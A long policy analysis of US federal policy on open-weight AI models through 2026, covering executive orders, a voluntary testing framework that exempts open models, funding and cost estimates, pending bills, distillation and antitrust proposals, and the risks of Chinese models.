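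The rule did not apply to published weights. US export controls generally exclude publicly available information. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them online for anyone to download. This approach makes some sense if the aim is to stop rivals from obtaining secret models, but it does not address the misuse of open ones.

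In May 2025, the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to apply the AI diffusion rule, whose licensing requirements were due to take effect on 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department promised a formal repeal notice and a replacement. The change mattered for chips and closed models, but not for developers of open models, who were already exempt.

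### From repeal to endorsement

President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NTIA's report, which the order had commissioned, remained available as advice. Trump has since described his AI policy as removing bureaucratic constraints on American developers.

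In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) set out the administration's support for open models. Its practical reasons include data privacy and academic research. Its strategic reason is that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values". Under the plan, developers choose between open and closed release, and the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

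According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the plan's main measures are improving the market for computing power and widening access to it through a national research programme. The plan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to check whether Chinese models follow Communist Party directives.

NTIA and the Action Plan reach similar conclusions for different reasons. NTIA favoured openness as long as the evidence of harm stayed weak, so new evidence could change its advice. The Action Plan's strategic argument depends less on such evidence, since a stronger Chinese open model makes the need for an American one seem more urgent even if the Chinese model also makes hacking easier.

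The next major document was the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March. It makes nonbinding recommendations to Congress. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, list its priorities as child safety, community protections, free speech, innovation, workforce readiness and limited preemption of state laws. Open models are not on that list, but they are indirectly affected by a recommendation that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. That recommendation does not distinguish between open and closed models.

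### The June 2026 order

The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026. An early draft of a new executive order would have asked companies to give the government up to 90 days to review powerful models, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Trump postponed signing it in May, and the final version cut the period to 30 days.

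Reports differ on when Trump signed. The official text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the date as 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works roughly as follows:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of hacking ability.
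- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen important systems before a wider release.

The order does not limit this review to closed models. It also states that the section on reviews does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. That wording protects open developers, who need to be able to publish their models.

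The protection limits only what that section authorises, so the government kept its other powers. Ten days later, it used one of them to make Anthropic stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in what Tech Brew describes as an export control order.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also doubted how voluntary the review would be, and asked whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. The Congressional Research Service worried instead that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

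### Kimi K3 arrives

When reporters asked about Chinese open models on 14 July, an unnamed senior official mentioned "plenty of ongoing work" beyond the June order. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) presents this as a sign that the White House might act on these models. The American startup Reflection AI had recently proposed its own framework for open models to the administration.

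Two days later, Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to customers. According to The Straits Times, the model made investors less confident that the American lead would last and raised doubts about the billions being spent on data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and improperly distilling American models. The newspaper also reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

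This alarm was mostly about competition. UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, and the public accusations were about chips and copying. Some officials considered restricting open-weight models, though restricting American ones would have done nothing about a Chinese competitor. Companies across the industry objected, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries in late July. The outcome might have been different if K3 had caused a serious attack that month.

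### The August exemption

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework required by the June order had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to AI companies the next day. The White House did not publish it, so the public knows its contents only from what people at or near the meeting told reporters.

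The news reports agree that the framework excludes open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters story, confirmed the exclusion with two sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three sources for it.

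The Wall Street Journal described the exemption as one for American open models and reported that only closed American models with leading hacking abilities would be tested (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The Straits Times reported that officials also said Chinese open models would not be tested either. The two accounts are consistent, since a programme for closed American models excludes both groups.

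Closed developers that take part face fairly demanding terms. While officials from several agencies review a model, its developer is to keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Axios reports that companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so the review could delay a release.

On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke at a security conference in Las Vegas with Reflection's chief executive. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), Cairncross called open source a "vital" part of American AI and said the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open models. The White House has not publicly explained the exemption, and Cairncross's remarks come closest to an explanation.

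The exemption may not be permanent. At the same meeting, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). None of the later reports describes a decision to do so.

### Support without much detail

Other documents that summer gave open models less attention than Cairncross's speech might suggest. A national security technology strategy dated August 2026 named 15 critical areas, including AI and autonomy, with 12 subfields. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the strategy warns that its lists are incomplete and the White House was still due to release a separate AI plan.

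On 29 September, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement mechanism.

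The accord covers companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and published accounts of it mention no exception for open ones. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so their promises could apply to open releases. Controls during training and an outside audit would work equally well for open and closed models, provided they came before the weights were published. Monitoring after release would cover only the copies the developer hosts.

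Several companies that matter for open models are not among the six signatories, including Amazon, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab. Jeff Bezos did attend the meeting, and Amazon published Ergo two months later.

The administration repeated its support on 24 November, when a White House official told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was its "clear and long-standing policy", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. People familiar with the matter said Trump and Vice-President JD Vance had just intervened to help Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models. The article cites only a few concrete steps, including public statements by Kratsios and the August exemption.

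### Was the exemption a good idea?

Supporters can point out that a voluntary review would not have reached Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said it was the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. If officials had included open models, only American developers, who were already behind, would have faced the delay.

This is right about China but is a weaker reason to leave out American models. A developer who found 30 days too burdensome could decline, at least on paper. But Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later, so some open developers would probably have felt pressure to join.

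The exemption is also meant to help companies that are trying to catch up. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers expected these companies to benefit from fewer obstacles. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But the framework covers only models with state-of-the-art abilities, so a startup with a weaker model would have had nothing to submit anyway. The exemption matters only for an open model that is good enough at hacking to fall under the framework, which is the kind of open model most worth testing.

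Cairncross argued more generally that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. That may be a good reason to avoid mandatory rules, but it doesn't explain why a flexible, voluntary test suits closed models and not open ones.

Critics argue more convincingly that testing matters most before an open release, because nobody can recall published weights. The August framework instead offers early testing to the developers who can most easily correct a mistake after release. It also doesn't follow NTIA's advice to define which open models need testing before publication.

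A review could help even if the government had no power to block the release. Under the June order, agencies also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Thirty days' notice of what a new open model can exploit would give the clearinghouse about twice as much time as Z.ai's two-week staged release of GLM-5.3 allowed. Large software makers would benefit most from the extra time.

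Critics also object that the framework leaves out Chinese models, which worry Washington most. It does, but CAISI has tested some of them anyway. It assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without any such framework, and it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI before Moonshot published the weights. When a Chinese developer releases a model in stages, American testers get some time to test the model, whether or not the developer means to cooperate.

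Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, said the exemption could help Chinese open developers. The effect would probably be small. If every leading American closed model came out 30 days late, open models that now trail by three to four months would trail by two to three. Companies could shorten the delay by preparing their launches during the review. Chinese developers would gain the same month if the framework also covered American open models, so his objection applies more to reviewing closed models than to exempting open ones.

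Some open developers may not want the exemption. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some argued that customers would move toward closed models that the government had reviewed. This is plausible because some buyers already choose American models over Chinese ones for security reasons. An American open developer whose model had been tested could show those buyers the result.

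The case for sparing small developers is good, but a capability threshold already does that. The framework would work better if it used the same threshold for open and closed models and let any American developer above it volunteer. That change would probably have affected no developers in August, but with Ergo close to Kimi K3.1 Pro on software tasks in December, it may soon affect one. Others want stronger obligations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory reviews of open and closed models, which would also slow his company's open competitors. Five Democratic senators asked Trump on 4 August to work with Congress on permanent testing for the most advanced American models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading labs release open models on a schedule after independent risk evaluations.

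### What binds a developer now

None of the federal measures described here currently requires an American developer to test an open model or ask permission before publishing its weights.

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | None; Trump cancelled it in January 2025 | Ordered the NTIA study |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Advice only | Recommended monitoring, no restrictions at that time |
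| Export rule, January 2025 | Officials told not to enforce it since May 2025 | Exempted published weights |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Statement of policy | Supports open models and leaves release to developers |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Not among its main priorities |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Makes no distinction between open and closed |
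| Testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary | Reportedly exempts them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No reported exemption for signatories' open models |

Ordinary law still applies to developers and users. The June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

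The unpublished parts are harder to plan for. The hacking threshold is classified, which is defensible because attackers and developers would know what to aim for if the test were public. The same reasoning does not apply to the framework itself, which was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that even the companies at the August meeting could not photograph the framework and had to rely on memory. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". The final text also had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom of information request for a copy.

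Open developers can't check the wording of an exemption they depend on, or easily find out whether officials have changed it. The uncertainty is greatest for companies that sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai do. The reported text protects open models "once they've been released", but nobody outside the meetings can say how it applies to an American model before release.

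## How can government support American open models?

Government support will probably do the most good where companies have little reason to pay: computing power for universities and small firms, fully open research models, shared data and outside tests. The public money now available is far too small to train a model that competes with the best Chinese ones. The government may not need to fund one, because Amazon and others already publish strong models at their own expense. Several bills in Congress would help a little, but none of the main ones had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. The one written specifically for open models, H.R. 10152, would mostly direct the Commerce Department to promote and study them.

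### Public computing power

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that funds much of American university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects and attracted more than 25 private partners. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, which supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will run. The programme itself still has no permanent legal status.

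The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in law. According to the House Science Committee, which passed the bill in July, NAIRR would serve researchers, teachers, students, small businesses and federal partners. A bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a similar bill. The committee's summary gives no cost, but in January 2023 the federal task force that designed NAIRR proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

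Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, hoped to combine the CREATE AI Act with other bills for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again. The CREATE AI Act has support in both parties, so it has a better chance than most of being reintroduced.

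The number of projects shows that researchers want the computing power, but not that NAIRR produces competitive open models. NAIRR isn't well suited to producing them because it divides its resources among hundreds of users, while a large training run needs thousands of chips at once. It suits work on existing models, and could support many studies the size of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining experiments.

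NSF's newer programme of regional AI hubs has a similar limit. It offers $100 million for up to ten hubs, but the money is for coordination, workforce development and faculty training. States, universities, philanthropists and companies are supposed to pool resources to supply the computing.

The White House's 2025 Action Plan proposed a cheaper approach for startups. Companies that need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts for it, so the White House wants to improve the financial market for computing. A working market would let a startup buy three months of chip time without committing to years, though the startup would still need the money to pay for it.

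### Grants for fully open models

In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia agreed to give Ai2 $152 million over five years to build fully open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. This deal is the clearest American example of public money going directly to an open developer.

Companies rarely publish their training data, code and checkpoints as Ai2 does, because doing so would help their competitors. Researchers need these materials to study how a model acquired an ability, or whether removing some of the data would have prevented it. A private company can't easily charge for the benefits of this research, which is the usual economic argument for a public grant. Nvidia has a commercial reason to contribute, since anyone who trains or runs Ai2's models needs chips.

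The ATOM Project, a campaign that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects started in 2025, has called for a much larger effort, including clusters of at least 10,000 leading chips for American open developers. It argues that China's leading AI laboratories work closely with universities, which gives researchers there enough computing power to train open models. It also argues that American research will lag until the United States and its partners invest directly in stronger open models and share how they made them.

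The comparison with China is suggestive, but Chinese open models also improved because of commercial competition, state support and, according to American officials, distillation. It is hard to say how much of their success an American grant programme would reproduce.

### What a competitive model would cost

The ATOM Project's cluster gives a rough way to price a competitive open developer. Suppose a laboratory rents 10,000 chips for a year:

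- 10,000 chips running for 8,760 hours make 87.6 million chip-hours.
- At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the computing costs $219 million.
- A staff of 100 at an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, costs $50 million.

The total is $269 million a year. It would be about $181 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and about $400 million at $4. This fits the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

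A single training run can cost much less. DeepSeek put the final run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and today's leading open models are several times larger. A laboratory would also have to keep spending, because a competitive model may fall well behind within months.

| Money on offer | Amount | What it pays for |
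|---|---|---|
| NSF's share of the Ai2 grant | $75 million over five years | Fully open models |
| Nvidia's share of the Ai2 grant | $77 million over five years | Fully open models |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | Mostly coordination and training people |
| NSF data systems | $83 million | Shared research data |
| CAISI, in a draft bill | $100 million a year for three years | Testing and voluntary standards |
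| Nvidia's science pledge | $1 billion over five years | Universities, quantum research and cloud services |

Only the funding in the first two rows goes directly to open models. It totals about $30 million a year, or 11% of the cost in the example. If Ai2 spent all of that money on computing at the same price, it could keep about 1,400 chips running.

That is still enough for useful work on smaller models. Olmicro's largest training run used 128 chips for about a week, which would cost roughly $54,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour. One year of the grant would cover hundreds of such runs.

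NVIDIA (2026) describes its pledge of $200 million a year as support for science and quantum computing, and doesn't promise any of it to developers of open language models. The pledge may therefore not change the comparison, despite its size.

Congress could afford a competitive laboratory, but it would use about 60% of NAIRR's proposed budget of roughly $433 million a year, leaving much less for hundreds of smaller projects. This seems a poor use of the money while Amazon, Nvidia and Meta release open models without government grants. The case for a laboratory would be stronger if those companies stopped, which is possible, since Meta has already closed its models once. A sensible compromise would be to increase funding for fully open models well below the frontier and maintain a team with the experience to build a larger one.

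### Shared data and tests

Small developers also lack good training data and reliable ways to show what their models can do. The industry letter that Microsoft published asks the government for shared datasets and tests as well as computing power.

Some of this is under way. NSF awarded the $83 million for data systems to projects that connect scientific datasets with computing and AI tools. H.R. 9341, which the House Science Committee passed with the CREATE AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training. Another bill in the package, H.R. 6461, would produce standard templates for documenting models. These measures cost little and would save small teams some work.

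The data bill needs care with biology, because it would start pilot programmes in biotechnology and biomanufacturing, while the best evidence on safeguards favours keeping dangerous biology out of training data. The guidelines could call for hazardous material to be marked, so that developers could download the rest without building their own filters.

Testing has the larger proposed budget. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The draft would also create testbeds for federal laboratories and companies to evaluate AI systems together. In July, the House Science Committee passed a related bill, H.R. 9363, that would set up a Center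 for AI Security and Innovation at NIST to evaluate risks but deny it any regulatory power.

Government tests could also help American developers commercially. A federal laboratory with a secret set of business tasks could compare Ergo with Kimi for a hospital or bank more reliably than either model's developer could.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the June draft would also require AI companies to give developers of open-source software access to advanced models that find and fix vulnerabilities. This could reduce the harm from open models, because those developers maintain much of the code that attackers would probe, but it wouldn't help anyone train an open model.

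### Federal purchasing and exports

An open model's weights are free, so an agency that wants to support the developer has to buy something else, such as hosting, fine-tuning or technical support. A large, dependable federal contract would give a startup like Reflection income it could plan around. The House chairmen call this "anchor demand."

Buying American open models requires little new money if agencies would have bought AI services anyway. But the government gets less for its money if agencies have to accept a worse product to support the policy. Nobody has published an estimate of how much federal demand would increase the supply of American open models. Some of the money would also go to cloud companies that host the models but didn't train them.

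Agencies could avoid much of this problem by specifying what they need. A contract could require that the agency be able to keep its own copy of the model, run it without an internet connection and move it to another host. Nobody could then switch off the agency's copy the way Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June. American open models would usually meet these terms, and a closed developer could compete by licensing its weights privately.

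The chairmen also want agencies and contractors to stop using Chinese models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, this would extend an order that banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Such a rule would push contractors toward American models regardless of price.

The government promotes AI exports partly through an order Trump signed in July 2025. It told the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete packages abroad, including chips, data centres, models and applications, with federal financing for some of them. The June draft bill would have NIST and the Energy Department work with friendly governments to promote American standards.

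A foreign company can download Ergo without help from Washington, so export support can only add what the download leaves out, such as loans for chips, local hosting or adaptation to the country's language. Chinese models lead in downloads and tend to have freer licences, so a subsidised data centre abroad might well run Qwen unless the American model is good enough to choose.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

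Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced H.R. 10152 on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). Five days later, the bill was on the agenda for a subcommittee markup, a session where members amend bills and vote on them (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026). The subcommittee passed it that day and sent it to the full committee.

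The bill would give the Commerce Department two jobs, as described in Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The first is to promote American open models. The department would identify what keeps people from adopting them, coordinate with the companies that make them, including startups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad.

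The second is assessment of models from foreign adversaries. The department would examine:

- risks to Americans' personal data and to companies' proprietary information;
- the security of the supply chain;
- accuracy and censorship;
- safeguards against misuse;
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other threats to national security.

It would publish the results and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. That comparison would be valuable because existing figures on adoption and price differ widely.

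The bill defines a "qualified open model" as one that US persons developed and made available. It excludes any model that a covered nation, or an entity it controls, developed or made available. Amazon's Ergo should meet the nationality test. Kimi K3.1 Pro should fail it even when an American company hosts it, because Moonshot developed it.

Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models. An American company "developed" such a model in one sense, but most of the training took place in China. If the model qualifies, the department could end up promoting Chinese weights under an American name. If it doesn't, some American startups lose the benefit. Congress should decide this explicitly, perhaps by requiring developers to name the base model.

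Evans's summary also covers whose models qualify, but not how open they must be. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, has commercial limits that the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't. A broad definition would do little harm in a bill that mainly promotes adoption, but it would matter more if a later law used it to award funding or exempt developers from safety duties.

The summary lists no grants or computing power, so the bill would probably cost little and have little effect by itself, but it could make later spending better informed.

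A *GT Voice* editorial in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accuses the bill of double standards for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but it has identified a real weakness. A company choosing between Ergo and Kimi needs to know how easily someone could misuse either model. The department should run the same safety tests on both, which would also benefit American developers whose models do well.

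H.R. 10152, a Republican bill in its early stages, is unlikely to become law before January, but the idea could survive the change of majority. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* quotes Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, as saying that the United States has "got to lead on open-source".

### The proposed national initiative

The House chairmen's report of 20 November goes further by recommending a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal purchasing and lawful access to American frontier models for training. According to Uren, the report also suggests a contest modelled on the DARPA challenges, in which the Pentagon's research agency offered prizes for robots and self-driving cars. Neither Uren nor Mint mentions a budget for the initiative.

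The unusual part is its training access, which would let American developers distil closed models with permission. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that companies tolerate distillation for small, less advanced models, but their terms of use forbid replicating a leading model without authorisation.

Buying 10 billion tokens of the closed models' answers at $25 per million would cost a developer $250,000, a tiny part of the $269 million in the earlier example. But the developer lacks the legal right to train on them. The government could try to secure that right by paying the closed companies for a licence, asking for one when it negotiates federal contracts, or passing a law that overrides their terms. A paid licence is the most realistic option, though the companies would charge a high price to help train their own competitors.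 Uren expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to fight eagerly over any such law.

The plan would also let Moonshot gain some of Claude's abilities without breaking Anthropic's terms, because it could download weights that an American developer had trained on Claude's answers and published. The same report proposes punishing illicit extraction, and a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that do it and consider sanctions. Unlimited lawful distillation in the United States would make those penalties less useful.

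Limiting access could reduce the leak. Closed companies could license answers from a model that is several months old, or only those on ordinary business tasks such as customer service and accounting. Leaving out hacking and biology would also avoid paying for the abilities that worry people most. An American open model trained on these answers might not lead on every benchmark, but it could be good enough for much of the work that DoorDash gives to Kimi.

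Many companies mainly want the government not to take open models away. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because of benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The initiative fits that request better than a ban would.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

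The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a trade that would need much less public money. Leading AI companies want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together to improve security and prevent distillation. In exchange, any company that claims this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

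The companies seem to want the protection. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems because the law is too unclear. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation they permit.

It is less clear that AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour enough to give away a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already begun sharing information to detect distillation, so the lack of a safe harbour hasn't stopped them completely. Suppose an older model earns a company $500 million a year and releasing it for free would halve that revenue. The company would accept the trade only if legal protection were worth more than $250 million a year. If it could get guidance from regulators without releasing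 a model, it would have little reason to release one. Lawfare surveys several other proposals for antitrust protection, and any that didn't require a release would undercut this one. Congress would have to offer the safe harbour only as part of the trade.

Some companies would also give up more than others in exchange for the protection. Amazon and Nvidia already publish models, so they would give up almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up the most, and their models are the ones the Manhattan Institute most wants released.

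The release schedule is a second difficulty. Kimi is only about three months behind the best closed models, so a model published a year after launch would be about nine months behind Kimi, and few businesses would choose it for its performance. Publishing after three months would match Kimi but cost the company far more in sales. A six-month delay might be tolerable for both sides, and it would still benefit buyers who can't use Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish is narrow.

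A six-month delay would often limit the added risk as well. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in October 2026 would have added less risk than publishing them in April, because by October anyone could download GLM-5.3. How much a delay reduces risk depends on Chinese developers continuing to catch up, so a fixed delay can't replace the evaluation.

A company that would rather not publish its model might want it to fail the safety evaluation, because the company could then keep its antitrust protection without releasing the weights. To prevent this, the law could require a company whose model fails to publish its most capable smaller or older model that passes. The law would also need a minimum standard for "capable", such as matching the best American open model on a private test. Otherwise, companies could satisfy the schedule with models nobody wants.

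*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a simpler obligation, requiring leading companies to publish small models that resemble their large ones. Researchers could study them, and the companies would lose fewer customers. Small models would compete less with Kimi, so the requirement would help science more than industrial policy.

The Manhattan Institute's trade is worth trying as a voluntary offer, but relying on it for the supply of open models would be risky because the companies that accept may be those that already release them.

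### Chinese prices and chosen firms

Some critics doubt that subsidies would let American developers match Chinese prices. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Washington is unlikely to want to cover similar losses for American companies.

It may not have to, because training is a fixed cost. If customers of the $269 million laboratory in the example used 100 trillion tokens of its model in a year, recovering the cost would add $2.69 to the price of every million tokens, nearly as much as Amazon charges for Ergo's output. If a grant or a parent company pays for the training, hosts need to charge only for computing and their own margin. An American model that is efficient to run can then compete, as Ergo did when it cost less per task than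 Kimi in Amazon's own tests. A Chinese company that sells access below the cost of computing could still undercut it, but the chairmen also found that Chinese developers have begun to seek more money from large customers.

The objection that subsidies favour chosen firms is harder to answer. Officials may pick the wrong startup, and the one they pick may spend its time lobbying for the next grant. A prize for the model that scores best on a test avoids that choice, but only companies that can pay for training in advance can enter. Giving out computing power in small allocations spreads the benefit but won't produce a frontier model. Requiring grant winners to publish their data and code, as Ai2 does with its own, is probably the best protection, because competitors also benefit from the money.

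Heavy testing rules could also favour large firms. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, and other critics see calls for more scrutiny of open models as possible regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Small developers would have less to fear from the tests if the government paid for them.

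### Tying public money to testing

The most serious objection is that subsidies could spread dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei argues that developers can't revoke or update weights once they are released, and this applies equally to a model that taxpayers paid for. If a subsidised model were better at hacking or biology than any earlier open model, the government would share responsibility for any resulting harm.

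Tech Policy Press argues that federal risk review should cover open models, and considers the reply that safeguards on them are pointless because people can sometimes remove them in minutes. That is a good reason to test a copy without its safeguards. A funding agreement could work like this:

1. Before the developer receives any computing power, it and the agency agree on which test results would stop or delay publication.
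2. When training ends, CAISI or a federal testbed examines the model, including a copy retrained to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible at hacking and biology.
3. The agency compares the results with the best open model already available and with one from a fixed earlier date.
4. If the model stays within the limits, the developer publishes the weights. If it doesn't, the developer offers only a hosted service, waits, or releases a weaker version.

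The agency should pay for the tests and make its final payment whatever the result. Otherwise, a small company that needed to publish to survive would have a strong reason to train the dangerous copy badly and report no problems.

The cost of testing is manageable. OpenAI's worst-case study assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Spending $1 million on a test would add less than half a percent to the $269 million example and use about 3% of one year of Ai2's grant, though a simpler test could be enough for a small research model. H.R. 9363 would deny the new centre regulatory power, but this arrangement doesn't need any, because the developer accepts the conditions when it accepts the grant.

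Grant conditions don't affect companies that don't want grants, and Amazon didn't need one to publish Ergo. Federal purchasing requirements could influence some of those companies. If agencies required the same test results from every bidder offering an open model, Amazon would have a commercial reason to let the government examine the next version of Ergo before publishing the weights.

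## Should the United States restrict Chinese open models?

Federal agencies and operators of sensitive systems have good reasons to limit their use of Chinese models. A general ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that build on those models. Critics have five concerns: data reaching China, hidden or biased behaviour, insecure code, dependence on a foreign supplier, and the copying of American models. Running a model on American computers largely solves the data problem but does not prevent Chinese developers from copying American models. The measures that seem to have slowed Chinese developers most make new models harder to build and do not restrict weights that people have already downloaded.

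### Data sent to China

DeepSeek's app and online service send what users type to servers in China, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave as a main reason for removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS warned that the company collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices, and that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems.

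None of this applies when an American company runs downloaded weights on its own machines or uses them through an American host. Airbnb said the few Chinese models it used ran only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Other software used with the model could still send data abroad, but a company can monitor its own network for such transfers.

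The risk also hasn't been proven publicly. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that DHS described what could happen but did not establish that DeepSeek had passed on government data. An agency doesn't need proof of a leak to stop sending sensitive text to China, but a rule about where the model runs would be enough to address this concern.

### Problems that remain on American servers

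Moving a model to an American data centre doesn't change how it behaves. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights of DeepSeek's models locally when it tested them in September 2025. The models would therefore have the same weaknesses if an American company hosted the same weights.

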